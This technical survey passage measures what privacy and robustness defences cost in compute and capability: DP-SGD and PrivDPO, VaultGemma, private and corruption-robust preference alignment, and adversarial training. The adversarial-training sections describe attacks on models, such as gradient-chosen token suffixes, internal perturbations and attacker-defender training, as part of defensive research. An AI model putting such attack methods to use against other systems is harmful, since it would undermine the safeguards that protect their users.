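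*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence against the assumption of a distinct safety direction, based on both the weights and the internal activity of language models. The directions that strengthened safe behaviour also strengthened useful behaviour, and prompts with different safety implications activated overlapping representations. Young's model allows for heavy overlap, since τ can be close to 1, but its angles mean little if nobody can isolate the safety direction.

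The model also describes only small changes, because a large change may rotate the directions. It averages over inputs, so it doesn't cover attacks that search for the worst input. Young expects the tax for safety against these attacks to be higher. Methods that project safety updates away from capabilities fit the theory, but Young doesn't count them as evidence because they would fit many other models too.

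### Turning robust estimators into private ones

In statistics, robustness usually means resistance to corrupted data, which is different from resistance to jailbreaks. A robust estimator is a procedure whose answer stays close to the truth even if an attacker replaces some fraction of the records. Privacy also limits how much the answer can depend on individual records, so we might expect some of the same computation to serve both requirements.

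*Robustness Implies Privacy in Statistical Estimation* (Hopkins, Kamath and colleagues, 2022) proves that a robust estimator can be turned into a private one. The method scores every possible answer by the smallest number of records that would have to change for the estimator to return something close to it. It then picks an answer at random, with probability proportional to e^(−ε × score).

Replacing one person's record changes each score by at most 1, so it changes each answer's weight by a factor of at most e^ε. Once the weights are rescaled to sum to 1, each probability changes by a factor of at most e^(2ε), which is a differential privacy guarantee. The answer is also likely to be accurate. A robust estimator moves far from the truth only if many records change, so distant answers have high scores and very low probabilities.

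For estimating the average of d-dimensional, normally distributed data to within an error a, the number of records needed is roughly

d/a² + d/(aε) + d × log(R)/ε,

where R is a known limit on the size of the average. The first term is the data that ordinary estimation needs, and privacy adds the other two. If we ignore constants, then at a = 0.1, ε = 1 and R = 100 the terms are 100d, 10d and 4.6d, so privacy adds about 15%. At ε = 0.1 it adds 146%. The private estimator is robust as well, and robustness adds no further term. Corruption does leave an error roughly proportional to the corrupted fraction, which more data can't remove.

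The overlap in data doesn't automatically extend to compute. The general method has to consider every way of changing the dataset, which is impractical. Hopkins and colleagues found versions for normally distributed data that run in polynomial time, meaning the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. To estimate how 100 variables vary together, their method needs on the order of 100², or 10,000, records, ignoring other factors. Earlier polynomial-time methods that were both private and robust needed about 100^3.5, or 10 million. Polynomial time can still be far too slow for a model with billions of parameters.

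A robust method is not necessarily private without the theorem's conversion. *Private Robust Estimation by Stabilizing Convex Relaxations* (2021) explains that privacy has to hold for every possible dataset, while robustness guarantees depend on assumptions about where the data came from. Privacy also requires the answer to be insensitive to ordinary records as well as outliers. The conversion applies fairly widely, and *Computation-Utility-Privacy Tradeoffs in Bayesian Estimation* (2026) extends it to estimates of a property of the dataset itself, such as its average.

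Safety requirements can also overlap when a model is in use, where they share compute. *Robust Privacy* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) runs a classifier on many noisy copies of each input and combines the answers. If the result provably stays the same for all nearby inputs, small changes can't fool the classifier, and an observer can't tell from the result which of those inputs the user submitted. The same extra forward passes therefore provide both robustness and privacy. In a test on a face classifier, the method reduced the success rate of an attack that reconstructs typical faces, from 73% to 4%. However, the method only limits what the model's answers reveal, and Jin and colleagues don't offer it as a replacement for private training.

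### Learning from private and corrupted preferences

The theory closest to language models concerns fine-tuning on human preferences, where people choose the better of two answers. Their choices may be sensitive, and some may be wrong or malicious.

A simple way to protect the choices is randomised response. Each person's choice flips with probability 1/(1 + e^ε), or 27% at ε = 1, before the developer sees it. If we code the choices as +1 and −1, flipping shrinks their average by a factor of (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1). The developer can correct for this by multiplying by the inverse,

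c(ε) = (e^ε + 1)/(e^ε − 1),

which is 2.16 at ε = 1. The correction restores the right average, but it also multiplies the random error by 2.16.

Changing choices after the random flipping gives an attacker more influence than changing them before it. The flipping weakens any false choices already present along with the true ones, and the correction restores both to their original strength. False choices introduced afterwards haven't been weakened, so the correction makes them 2.16 times as influential.

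*A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (Zhou, Wu and Orabona, 2025) proved error bounds in which the effects of privacy and corruption add if the data is corrupted before it is privatised, but include a multiplicative term if it is corrupted afterwards. The proof assumes that the reward, a number for how good an answer is, depends linearly on known features of the prompt and answer. In experiments on GPT-2 Large, a small language model from 2019, corruption after privatising also did more harm. *SquareχPO* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern without the linear assumption. It also found additive effects when a trusted developer saw the real choices and protected only the finished model, but the algorithm for that case is too slow to use.

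Weng, He and Zhou (2025), in *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment*, later tightened these results. Let n be the number of labelled pairs, q the corrupted fraction, M the number of candidate models and p the allowed chance of failure. Up to a constant, the trained model's average reward falls short of the best candidate's by at most

κ × [c(ε) × √(log(M/p)/n) + q] if corruption comes first, and

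κ × [c(ε) × √(log(M/p)/n) + c(ε) × q] if privatising comes first.

The factor κ depends on the range of rewards and on how well the data cover the answers that the best model would give.

Suppose that the square-root term is 0.02 and that 1% of the choices are corrupt. Leaving out κ and the constants, the bounds at ε = 1 are:

| Preference data | Error bound |
|---|---|
| Neither private nor corrupted | 0.020 |
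| Corrupted only | 0.030 |
| Private only | 0.043 |
| Corrupted, then privatised | 0.053 |
| Privatised, then corrupted | 0.065 |

The fourth and fifth figures exactly match the additive value, 0.043 + 0.030 − 0.020, and the multiplicative value, 0.043 × 0.030/0.020, respectively. The same two problems can therefore combine additively or multiplicatively, depending only on which comes first.

The difference is larger when measured in labels. Random error falls with the square root of the number of labels, so offsetting a factor of 2.16 takes 2.16², or 4.7, times as many. *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (2025) expresses the same loss as a smaller effective sample size. In the example, returning to the non-private error of 0.030 would take 4.7 times as many labels if corruption comes first and about 27 times as many if privatising comes first. If privatising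 comes first and corruption is 2% instead of 1%, no number of labels would be enough, because the corruption term alone would exceed the non-private error.

These calculations treat the bounds as actual errors, which they may not be. Weng and colleagues show that their bounds can't be improved except in the factor κ, but κ is at least 400 if rewards range from 0 to 3. The ratios between the bounds are therefore more informative than the bounds' absolute sizes. A better proof can also lower a bound without any change to the method. For SquareχPO at 1% corruption, a better proof reduced the corruption term from 0.1 (the earlier √q) to 0.01.

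Simpler problems follow the same pattern. *Robust Estimation of Discrete Distributions under Local Differential Privacy* (2022) studies how to estimate how often each of d categories occurs. If the data are corrupted after being privatised, the corruption error is multiplied by √d/ε, where ε is the privacy parameter (a factor of 10 for 100 categories and ε = 1), whereas corruption before privatising gives exactly the sum of the separate errors. The bound in *Robust and differentially private stochastic linear bandits* (2023), which studies how to learn which actions bring the highest reward, multiplies both the ordinary error and the corruption error by a privacy factor of 1 + 1/ε.

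Extra labels increase compute only during fine-tuning. If fine-tuning uses 2% of training compute and its compute is proportional to the number of labelled pairs, 4.7 times as many labels would raise total training compute by about 7%. Collecting the labels would probably be the larger expense, since people would have to make 4.7 times as many comparisons. The privacy gained would be narrow, because randomised response hides which answer a person preferred but not the prompt or the answers.

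## Measured cost of differentially private training

To protect whole records, including their text, developers normally use DP-SGD, which makes training less compute-efficient in two ways. Computing a separate gradient for each example slows the hardware, though better software can reduce the slowdown. The added noise also makes each training step less informative, so developers need much larger batches and a smaller model. Faster software can't reduce this second loss because it is statistical.

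### One step of DP-SGD

Each step has five parts:

1. The program draws a random batch, in which every record has the same small chance of appearing.
2. It computes the gradient g for each record in the batch.
3. It clips the gradients, which means multiplying any gradient longer than a limit C by C/‖g‖ so that its length becomes C.
4. It averages the clipped gradients and adds random noise to the average, drawn separately for each parameter.
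5. It passes the noisy average to an ordinary optimiser, which updates the model.

Clipping ensures that one record can change the sum of the gradients by at most C, and the noise is large enough to hide a change of that size. Every step still reveals a little about the records, so an accounting program uses ε, δ, the number of records, the batch size and the number of steps to calculate how much noise the whole run needs.

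### The engineering cost of clipping

In a typical layer, the inputs for one example form a table A with one row for each of its T tokens. The backward pass produces a matching table G, which shows how each of the layer's outputs affects the error. The example's gradient for that layer is the matrix product AᵀG. Ordinary training computes the sum of these products over the batch in one large multiplication, but DP-SGD also needs the length of each example's product.

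The most direct method of differentially private training, used by the software library Opacus, stores a separate gradient for every example. *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (Jiang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single example's gradient takes more than 100 gigabytes of memory for a model with 32 billion parameters.

Fast gradient clipping saves memory by running the backward pass twice. The first pass computes the length of each example's gradient, one layer at a time, without storing the gradient. The program then scales down the loss of every example whose gradient is longer than the clipping threshold, and an ordinary backward pass on the scaled losses gives the sum of the clipped gradients. By the usual counting rule, the extra backward pass raises compute from 6 to about 10 FLOPs per parameter per token, or 1.67 times as much.

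Ghost clipping also uses two passes but doesn't form the individual gradients. It computes the squared length of AᵀG from AAᵀ and GGᵀ, two T-by-T tables, so its memory use depends on the length of the text instead of the size of the layer. It therefore saves memory only on short texts. For a layer of 8,192 by 2,048, the formulas in *Efficient DP-SGD for LLMs with Randomized Clipping* (Ullah, Aketi and colleagues, 2026) give 16.8 million stored numbers per example for fast gradient clipping. Ghost clipping needs 2.1 million for a text of 1,024 tokens, but 33.6 million for one of 4,096. A later method called book-keeping reduces the compute for the second pass.

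FlashDP reduces how much data moves between a chip's large, slow memory and its small, fast memory. Opacus writes each gradient to the large memory, then fetches it back to measure it, clip it and add noise. FlashDP does this work in the fast memory, one block at a time, and moves only the finished result and the measured lengths. The figures below are the speeds and memory use that *FlashDP* reports for GPT-2 models with two texts per batch, divided by those for ordinary training.

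| Method | Running time, GPT-2 small | Running time, GPT-2 large | Memory, GPT-2 large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opacus | 1.9× | 1.8× | 1.23× |
| Ghost clipping | 3.5× | 1.8× | 0.90× |
| Book-keeping | 1.7× | 1.5× | 1.23× |
| FlashDP | 1.4× | 1.15× | 1.00× |

All four methods had a lower overhead on the larger model. On Llama-13B, which has 13 billion parameters, FlashDP ran at 90% of ordinary speed on four chips, a running-time overhead of about 1.11×. These tests clipped each layer's part of the gradient separately. FlashDP doesn't support the standard method of clipping the gradient as a whole.

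Ullah and colleagues estimate the length of each gradient instead of calculating it exactly. They multiply G by a random table with only 32 columns, which gives a small product whose length is close to the true one. On the 8,192-by-2,048 layer, with texts of 4,096 tokens, finding the lengths took 98% fewer FLOPs than with fast gradient clipping, and peak memory was 39% lower. The second backward pass remains, so by the counting rule the total falls only from about 10 FLOPs per parameter per token to about 8. The developer also has to add slightly more noise to keep the same guarantee, because when an estimate is too low, the clipped gradient is still longer than the limit. At ε = 0.7, the strictest setting tested, the noise was about 7% larger.

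Developers who use standard tools can still face a much larger slowdown. When Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned the three-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-3B, DP-SGD took six times as long as ordinary training. Large training runs usually divide a model's parameters and gradients among many chips, but the standard software for this can't clip each example's gradient. Each chip therefore had to hold the whole model and its gradients, which took more than 80 gigabytes, and larger models ran out of memory. This limit seems to come from the software, not from DP-SGD itself. Google designed its own library to work with models and data divided among machines, and *JAX-Privacy* (2026) reports that the company has used it to fine-tune models with several billion parameters on thousands of machines.

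### The statistical cost of noise

The noise in DP-SGD has a standard deviation of σC/B for each parameter, where B is the batch size and σ, the noise multiplier, comes from the accounting program. Across M parameters, the total length of the noise is about

σ × C × √M / B.

*VaultGemma* gives σ as 0.614 and the average batch as 517,989 sequences. With about a billion parameters, the noise is roughly 0.04 × C long. The averaged gradient can be at most C long, and is in practice much shorter because the gradients of different examples partly cancel out. With the same σ and a batch of 1,024, the noise would be about 19 × C long, far longer than the gradient. A smaller batch would allow a somewhat smaller σ, because each record would be used less often, but the reduction would be far too small to make up the difference.

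The formula may also explain why private training favours small models. Ten times as many parameters make the noise vector about three times as long, and a larger model leaves less compute for large batches.

*Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* measures this trade-off with BERT models, which learn to fill in hidden words. The models ranged from 4.5 million to 778 million parameters and trained for up to 128,000 steps, with 1,024 texts of 512 tokens in each batch. The researchers tried three learning rates and 18 levels of noise, as well as no noise.

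Strong privacy requires huge batches, but the researchers trained with smaller ones and calculated their recommended settings from the results. They assumed that the effect of privacy on the loss depends mainly on the ratio of noise to batch size. They measured the loss at many values of this ratio, then used the accounting program to find the combinations of ε, batch size and number of records that would produce each value.

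In one check of this assumption, with the ratio fixed, the smallest model sometimes learned better with smaller batches. In one test, its loss was 3.59 with batches of 128, 3.97 with batches of 512 and 4.06 with batches of 8,192. The researchers couldn't explain the pattern, but the small difference in loss between batches of 512 and 8,192 gives some reason to trust predictions for large batches.

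For the same compute, the best models trained with differential privacy were at least ten times smaller than the best ordinary ones. At 10²² FLOPs, the best size was about 100 million parameters with privacy and about 10 billion without. Ordinary models use compute efficiently at around 20 training tokens per parameter, while at ε between 1 and 10 the best private models typically used 1,000 to 100,000.

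Choosing the right settings can save a lot of compute. The study compared its best settings with three plausible training plans, each using 10¹⁹ FLOPs and 10 million records. The first plan trained a large model with small batches, close to what ordinary scaling laws recommend. The others used smaller models and larger batches. The best settings matched the best plan with a fifth of the compute, and matched the large-model plan with less than a hundredth. Simply adding DP-SGD to an ordinary training plan can therefore inflate the measured overhead 100-fold.

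### When more compute stops helping

In the main text of the scaling-law study, extra compute almost stops helping at about 10²⁰ FLOPs and a model size of 114 million parameters, given 100 million records and ε = 1. A table in the appendix gives 5.2 × 10²¹ FLOPs for the same case, about 50 times as much. The paper doesn't explain the difference. Perhaps the lower figure marks where the curve begins to flatten and the higher one where it is almost flat.

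The appendix also shows how this point changes with the number of records and with ε:

| Records | ε | Compute where gains stop (FLOPs) | Best model size (parameters) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 1 | 3.8 × 10¹⁹ | 17 million | 3.73 |
| 10 million | 4 | 3.8 × 10²⁰ | 49 million | 2.81 |
| 100 million | 1 | 5.2 × 10²¹ | 130 million | 2.26 |
| 100 million | 4 | 4.4 × 10²² | 330 million | 1.66 |
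| 1 billion | 1 | 8.5 × 10²² | 330 million | 1.36 |

At ε = 1, going from 10 million to 100 million records increases the amount of useful compute about 140-fold. According to these fits, a private model trained on 100 million records at ε = 1 will never match an ordinary model that reaches a loss of 2, so no capability-matched figure exists.

The figures are less certain for large amounts of compute. In the row for 100 million records and ε = 1, the model would see each record about 128 times, but the researchers' own runs made less than one pass over the data. They say their method better fits a case where each person contributes a steady supply of new text and the guarantee covers all of it.

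The study estimates that efficiently training a billion-parameter model with differential privacy, at an ε of about 10, could require data from a billion people and roughly 10²³ FLOPs. Google later trained a model of about this size with a stricter ε and far more records.

### What VaultGemma cost

VaultGemma trained for 100,000 steps on batches averaging 517,989 sequences of 1,024 tokens, for a total of about 53 trillion tokens. With one billion parameters, the counting rule gives

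6 × 10⁹ × 5.3 × 10¹³ ≈ 3.2 × 10²³ FLOPs.

The dataset contained 13 trillion tokens, so training used each one about four times on average. At 20 tokens per parameter, the same compute would train an ordinary model with about 51 billion parameters.

Google's team placed a full copy of the model on each of 2,048 chips. Each chip processed four sequences at a time, 64 times before each model update, so a step could process up to 524,288 sequences, slightly more than the average batch. The team also cut the sequence length to 1,024 tokens, which saved compute and made the large batches feasible.

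The nearest ordinary model is Gemma 3 1B, which trained on two trillion tokens according to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025). By the same rule, it took about 1.2 × 10²² FLOPs, so VaultGemma used about 26.5 times as much compute. It still scored much lower on most tests:

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing a likely continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
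| ARC-Easy (school science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Social IQA (everyday social situations) | 46.2 | 49.3 | not reported |
| TriviaQA (recalling facts) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

The capability-matched overhead should therefore be higher than 26.5, because VaultGemma would need still more compute to catch up, if it could at all. Some of the gap in factual recall may come from the privacy guarantee itself. According to *VaultGemma*, the model essentially doesn't know a fact that appears in only one training sequence.

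The figure of 26.5 leaves out a potentially large part of Gemma 3's compute. Gemma 3 was trained by distillation, in which a model learns to imitate the predictions of a teacher model. If the teacher had 27 billion parameters and processed every token once, its forward passes would have taken about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOPs, nine times as much as training the small model. Including them would lower the ratio to about 2.7. The two models also differ in design and training data, so a clean measurement would need a version of VaultGemma trained without differential privacy, on the same data and with its own best settings.

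VaultGemma offers some support for the scaling laws. Its team refined the earlier method, for instance by fitting the best learning rate from seven runs at each setting, and predicted the final loss to within 1%. However, for the ordinary 70-billion-parameter model discussed earlier, a 1% error in the loss would correspond to an error in compute of about a factor of two.

Better clipping software wouldn't reduce VaultGemma's 3.2 × 10²³ FLOPs, because the counting rule already leaves out the small amount of arithmetic that clipping needs. Almost all the extra compute comes from the number of tokens. Running time, though, also depends on the time per token, so the two increases multiply. If each private token took 1.11 times as long as an ordinary one, a 26.5-fold increase in tokens would raise the total time by a factor of 29. If each took six times as long, as in the test by Jiang and colleagues,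 the factor would be 159. Reducing the token increase requires more records, a looser ε, or a new training method that gives the same guarantee with less noise.

VaultGemma appears to have remained the largest openly released model with differentially private pretraining in 2026. *JAX-Privacy* names it as Google's example of private pretraining, and Jiang and colleagues wrote in August that work on private pretraining had mainly focused on models with around one billion parameters. The larger private models in 2026 publications were trained with differential privacy only during fine-tuning.

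### Making only the fine-tuning private

Many developers start with an ordinary pretrained model and apply differential privacy only when they fine-tune it on sensitive data. *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (2026), for example, does this with a code-completion model. Limiting privacy to fine-tuning reduces the added compute. If fine-tuning takes 2% of training compute and privacy multiplies that stage by 26.5, total compute rises by a factor of 1.51. The 26.5 is an assumption carried over from pretraining, because the scaling-law study didn't cover fine-tuning, where the best settings may be quite different.

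The loss of capability can also be small. Ullah and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B with randomised clipping at ε = 2. The model reached 95.6% accuracy on a news classification test, compared with 95.2% without privacy. It matched the ordinary model on question answering, at about 61%, but its score for summarising legislation fell from 0.493 to 0.480. Under a stricter guarantee, ε = 0.7, accuracy on the news test fell to 64% and varied widely between runs.

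The guarantee then covers only the fine-tuning data. *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, 2026) describes the aim as protecting specific fine-tuning datasets from extraction attacks. To test what private pretraining adds, Google's team gave VaultGemma the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages and checked whether it continued them with the next 50. VaultGemma produced no exact or near matches, whereas every ordinary Gemma model they tested reproduced some passages. Privately fine-tuning one of those ordinary models would not give its pretraining data the same protection.

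Fine-tuning on human preferences has been harder to combine with DP-SGD. Jiang and colleagues tested the combination using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the answer that a person chose over the one they rejected. The DPO loss was 0.693 before training. After one pass over the data, it was 0.62 without privacy and 0.688 with DP-SGD, even at a loose ε of 16. The private model ranked 55% of test pairs correctly, compared with 64% for the ordinary model and 50% for guessing. Changing the clipping limit didn't help. However, Jiang and colleagues report a batch size of 64 for all their experiments, which is very small for private training, so the model would probably have learned more in a better-planned run.

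Jiang and colleagues developed a much cheaper method, PrivDPO, for cases where the prompts and answers aren't sensitive and only the person's choice needs protection. For one pair of answers, the DPO gradient is

−β × ψ × v.

Here β is a fixed setting and v depends only on the text and the current model. The number ψ lies between 0 and 1 and is larger when the model disagrees with the person's choice. If the person had chosen the other answer, ψ would become ψ − 1 and nothing else would change. PrivDPO therefore has to disguise only one number per pair, whereas DP-SGD adds noise to every parameter.

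At ε = 1, PrivDPO raises ψ by 0.58 with 73% probability and otherwise lowers it by 1.58. These changes average to zero, so the training signal is correct on average. The two possible values are 2.16 apart, which is also the correction factor for randomised response at this ε. The program makes the change by multiplying each pair's loss by a random weight, so it doesn't need individual gradients and works when a model is divided among chips.

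PrivDPO took almost no extra training time. On Qwen2.5-3B at ε = 1, the model ranked 63.6% of pairs correctly, compared with 64.8% without privacy and 60.3% with uncorrected randomised response. A model with 32 billion parameters trained with PrivDPO ranked 65.2% correctly at ε = 0.5. Developers usually fine-tune on the preferred answers before DPO, but this would reveal people's choices, so Jiang and colleagues trained equally on both answers in each pair at that stage.

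PrivDPO adds little compute because it protects only the choice between answers, not the prompts or the answers themselves. A second pass over the same data would double its ε. This ε can't be compared directly with the ε of 16 in the DP-SGD test, which limits what the model reveals about the entire record rather than a single choice.

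## Measured cost of adversarial training and safety fine-tuning

Private training takes a lot of compute mainly because the added noise makes each step less informative. Adversarial training adds compute more directly, because before each update the computer has to search for inputs that the model gets wrong. Safety fine-tuning takes little compute, but it can make the model much less capable.

### The attack loop

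Adversarial training for an image classifier puts one optimisation problem inside another. The attack looks for the small change δ to a picture x that raises the model's error the most. Training then looks for parameters θ that keep the error low anyway:

minimise over θ the sum over all pictures of [ maximum over allowed δ of error(x + δ, y; θ) ],

where y is the correct label. A change is usually allowed if it alters no colour value by more than a set limit, such as 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

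Finding the worst change exactly is impractical, so developers approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). The program starts by making a small random change to the picture. It runs the altered picture through the network, forward and backward, to find how each pixel affects the error. It then adjusts each pixel slightly in the direction that raises the error, and trims any change that exceeds the limit. After K rounds, it does an ordinary training pass on the altered picture and updates the parameters.

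That makes K attack passes and one training pass, so Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) estimate in *Adversarial Training for Free!* that adversarial training takes roughly K + 1 times as much compute as ordinary training. Their own timings were a little lower. The last column below counts each attack pass as two-thirds of a training pass, because an attack doesn't need parameter gradients.

| Image dataset | Attack steps | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Measured factor | K + 1 | 1 + 2K/3 |
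|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 7 | 780 min | 5,418 min | 6.9 | 8 | 5.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2 | 811 min | 2,053 min | 2.5 | 3 | 2.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 7 | 811 min | 5,157 min | 6.4 | 8 | 5.7 |

All three measured factors fall between the two estimates, so K + 1 is a slight overestimate. These factors measure overhead at fixed training effort. On CIFAR-10, the seven-step model classified 87% of unaltered pictures correctly, compared with 95% for the ordinary model. Closing that gap would take extra compute, if it were possible at all. Under a 20-step attack, the seven-step model classified 46% of pictures correctly, while the ordinary model classified none correctly.

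### Early shortcuts for images

Shafahi and colleagues removed nearly all of the overhead by using each backward pass to compute the gradients for both the parameters and the image, then updating both at once. Their method trains on each batch several times in a row so that the attack can strengthen over several updates, and makes proportionally fewer passes over the dataset. With eight repeats, training took 785 minutes, about the same as ordinary training, and the model was as robust as the one trained against a seven-step attack.

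Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) found in *Fast is better than free* that training with a single large attack step, which researchers had dismissed as too weak, works if the attack starts from a random change to the image. Each example then needs two passes. With general speed-ups such as lower-precision arithmetic, their model trained in 12 minutes and classified 46% of attacked images correctly. Seven-step training with the same speed-ups took 69 minutes and reached 51%.

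The one-step method can also fail completely. When Wong and colleagues raised the step size from 10 to 16 colour levels, the model still classified 86% of unaltered pictures correctly but got 0% right under a multi-step attack. It had learned to resist only the weaker one-step attack used in training. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) found that a random start doesn't prevent this failure when the attacker can make larger changes to the pictures. A developer who saves compute on the search therefore has to use some of the savings to test the model against stronger attacks.

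### Adversarial training of language models

An attacker can't change a word by a tiny amount, so the pixel method doesn't carry over directly to text. One option is to try many replacement tokens. Another is to alter the numbers that represent the text inside the network, where small changes are possible and gradients show which ones raise the error.

*Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares these options on language models that classify text. The figures below are for Llama-3.1-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model, labelling film reviews as positive or negative. The paper reports FLOPs per training example of 512 tokens. The overhead factors are those figures divided by 2.46 × 10¹³ FLOPs, the amount ordinary fine-tuning needs per example under the usual counting rule. The attack in the last column appends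 a string of tokens chosen using gradients to the review.

| Training method | FLOPs per example | Overhead factor | Attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | not applicable | 1 | 97% |
| Search through actual tokens (R2D2) | 3.75 × 10¹⁵ | 152 | 58% |
| Changes to the numbers representing the input (CAT) | 1.85 × 10¹⁴ | 7.5 | 8% |
| Changes to a middle layer (LAT) | 1.67 × 10¹⁴ | 6.8 | 2% |
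| LAT with a reduced model for the search | 1.40 × 10¹⁴ | 5.7 | 15% |

The compute factor for one requirement can therefore range from about 6 to 150, depending on the method, and in this test the most compute-intensive method gave the weakest protection. He and colleagues note that more rounds of training might improve that protection. LAT used eight attack steps but took less compute than the nine passes given by K + 1, even though each update trained on both the original and the altered example. It took less because its attack passes skip the parameter gradients and their backward part stops at the layer under attack.

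The last row is He and colleagues' own method, which searches for attacks on a copy of the model with some neurons removed and trains only a tiny set of added parameters. On a smaller model, removing a quarter of the neurons in the copy's feed-forward layers cut compute per step by 20% but raised the attack success rate from 26% to 33%. Removing half raised it to 89%, because the attacks found on the copy during training no longer worked on the full model. On a model with three billion parameters, the full method used 41% fewer FLOPs than LAT but took only 13% less time.

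Chatbots have to resist more varied attacks than a review classifier. *MixAT* (2025) found that training only on fast internal changes or only on slow token searches generalised poorly, and that combining the two made models considerably more robust. *From Strategy Search to Policy Learning* (2025) trained an attacking model and a defending model against each other. At the seven-billion-parameter scale, one round of search and training took about 1.5 hours on eight H800 chips, so the default four rounds took about 48 chip-hours. Most of the improvement came in the first two rounds.

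For comparison, *Alignment Pretraining* reports about 20,000 hours on similar chips to train a model of nearly the same size from scratch. The 48 hours would add about 0.24% to that if the developer does adversarial training only after pretraining.

Testing an adversarially trained model also takes compute. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026), adversarially training a three-billion-parameter reward model, which scores other models' answers, took about 36 chip-hours, and the heaviest robustness test of the finished model took another 24.

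### The Trust Tax study

Most studies measure the cost of one defence. Kandakatla's *The Trust Tax of Privacy and Robustness* measures the running time, energy and money used by both adversarial training and DP-SGD on the same chip, an NVIDIA V100. The three tasks were classifying small pictures, judging whether sentences are positive or negative, and predicting shop sales from tabular data. The attacks used ten steps, and DP-SGD ran on the standard Opacus software with ε set to 8, 4 and 2. Each figure is an average over three runs, except that Kandakatla excluded two faulty baseline runs on the sales data.

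| Task and model | Defence | Cost factor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures, ResNet-18 (11.2 million parameters) | Ten-step adversarial training | 4.07 | 60.2% correct under attack |
| Pictures, ResNet-18 | DP-SGD, ε = 8 | 3.55 | Accuracy falls from 86.7% to 56.4% |
| Pictures, ResNet-18 | DP-SGD, ε = 4 | 3.55 | Accuracy falls to 53.3% |
| Pictures, ResNet-18 | DP-SGD, ε = 2 | 3.54 | Accuracy falls to 45.9% |
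| Sales, small network (2,400 parameters) | DP-SGD, ε = 8 | 2.96 | Prediction error rises by 31.2% |
| Sentences, DistilBERT (66.4 million parameters) | Ten-step adversarial training | about 1.0 | No loss of accuracy |

The compute overhead of privacy hardly changed with ε because every private run made the same number of passes over the data. A smaller ε only required more noise, which takes no extra time to add, but it lowered accuracy. If a capability-matched factor exists, it would therefore be well above 3.55 and would rise as ε fell.

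Both defences could probably have had lower overhead. Kandakatla used standard software and left out the faster variants of each defence to measure the overhead a typical developer would face. Accuracy under DP-SGD also depends on settings such as batch size, and Kandakatla didn't search for the best ones. The 60.2% accuracy under attack is probably an overestimate, because Kandakatla tested the model with the same kind of ten-step attack used to train it.

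Kandakatla never trained a model with both defences, so the study doesn't show how their costs combine. For the picture task, the additive rule gives 4.07 + 3.55 − 1 = 6.6 times the ordinary cost, and the multiplicative rule gives 4.07 × 3.55 = 14.4 times. The additive figure is more plausible if the attack search runs outside the private calculation and the joint run makes the same number of passes. However, a model that has to recover from a 30-point loss of accuracy would probably need more passes.

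### Why the same attack cost four times as much on pictures and nothing on text

Adversarial training with ten attack steps should take between 7.7 and 11 times as long as ordinary training. Kandakatla measured a factor of 4.07 on images and about 1.0 on text. The baseline may explain much of the shortfall on images, because an ordinary training run also spends time loading and preparing data, starting operations on the chip and recording results, and the attack loop repeats little of this work.

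If forward and backward passes take a share u of the ordinary running time, ten attack passes add between 6.7u and 10u. The measured increase was 3.07, so u would be between 31% and 46%. Kandakatla found that the baseline used the chip's specialised arithmetic units heavily during the image-processing operations, but we can't infer from this how much time passed between those operations.

The text result is harder to explain this way. Ten full attack passes could add less than 5% to the total only if the network's own passes took less than 1% of the ordinary running time. Kandakatla suggests that the model and dataset were so small that data loading and other fixed work took most of the time. However, DistilBERT has about six times as many parameters as the image model. Parameter counts are only a rough guide to computation, because an image network uses each parameter many times per image,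 but they give no reason to think the text model needed much less computation.

The text runs may have spent less computation on generating attacks than the picture runs. The study defines its attack by a limit on changes to pixel values and doesn't explain how it applied that limit to sentences. It also doesn't report the text model's accuracy under attack, which would show whether the training had made it more robust. The estimates by He and colleagues for language-model classifiers, about seven times the ordinary compute for eight attack steps, are a better guide to how much compute adversarial training on text requires.

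*Diagnosing and Mitigating Modality Interference in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) adds one attack step to the fine-tuning of models that handle both pictures and text. The paper estimates that this takes 66% more FLOPs, but reports a much smaller increase in running time. The estimate treats the attack's backward pass as negligible. By He and colleagues' counting method, one attack step followed by training on both versions of the example takes 16 FLOPs per parameter per token instead of 6, or 2.7 times as much. If running time rose by much less than 66%, ordinary fine-tuning was probably using the chips inefficiently.

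An overhead factor in running time therefore depends partly on how inefficient the baseline was. If a developer speeds up data loading, the ordinary run gets shorter but the attack takes as long as before, so the factor rises even though total time falls. Developers of large models work hard to keep their chips busy, so the FLOP count is probably a better guide for them than a 4× factor from a small image classifier.

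### How little compute safety fine-tuning takes

*Alignment Pretraining* shows the scale of ordinary safety fine-tuning. Its models had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens. Supervised fine-tuning then taught them to imitate example answers in 2.15 million conversations, about 150,000 (7%) of which concerned safety. Two passes over all the conversations came to about four billion tokens, or 0.7% of all training tokens. If the safety conversations were of average length, they took about 0.05% of training compute.

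Preference training followed, using 270,000 pairs of answers, of which 26,000 concerned safety. Assuming similar lengths and one pass over the data, the safety pairs added about another 0.01%.

Safety fine-tuning's share of training compute could be much larger at a company that spends heavily on post-training. Cursor used 85% of the compute for its coding model at that stage. If 7% of that post-training compute went to safety, it would make up about 6% of all training compute. Safety training by reinforcement learning could raise the share further because the model has to generate the answers it learns from. Even so, a factor of 1.06 is small compared with the factors for private or adversarial training at the same stage.

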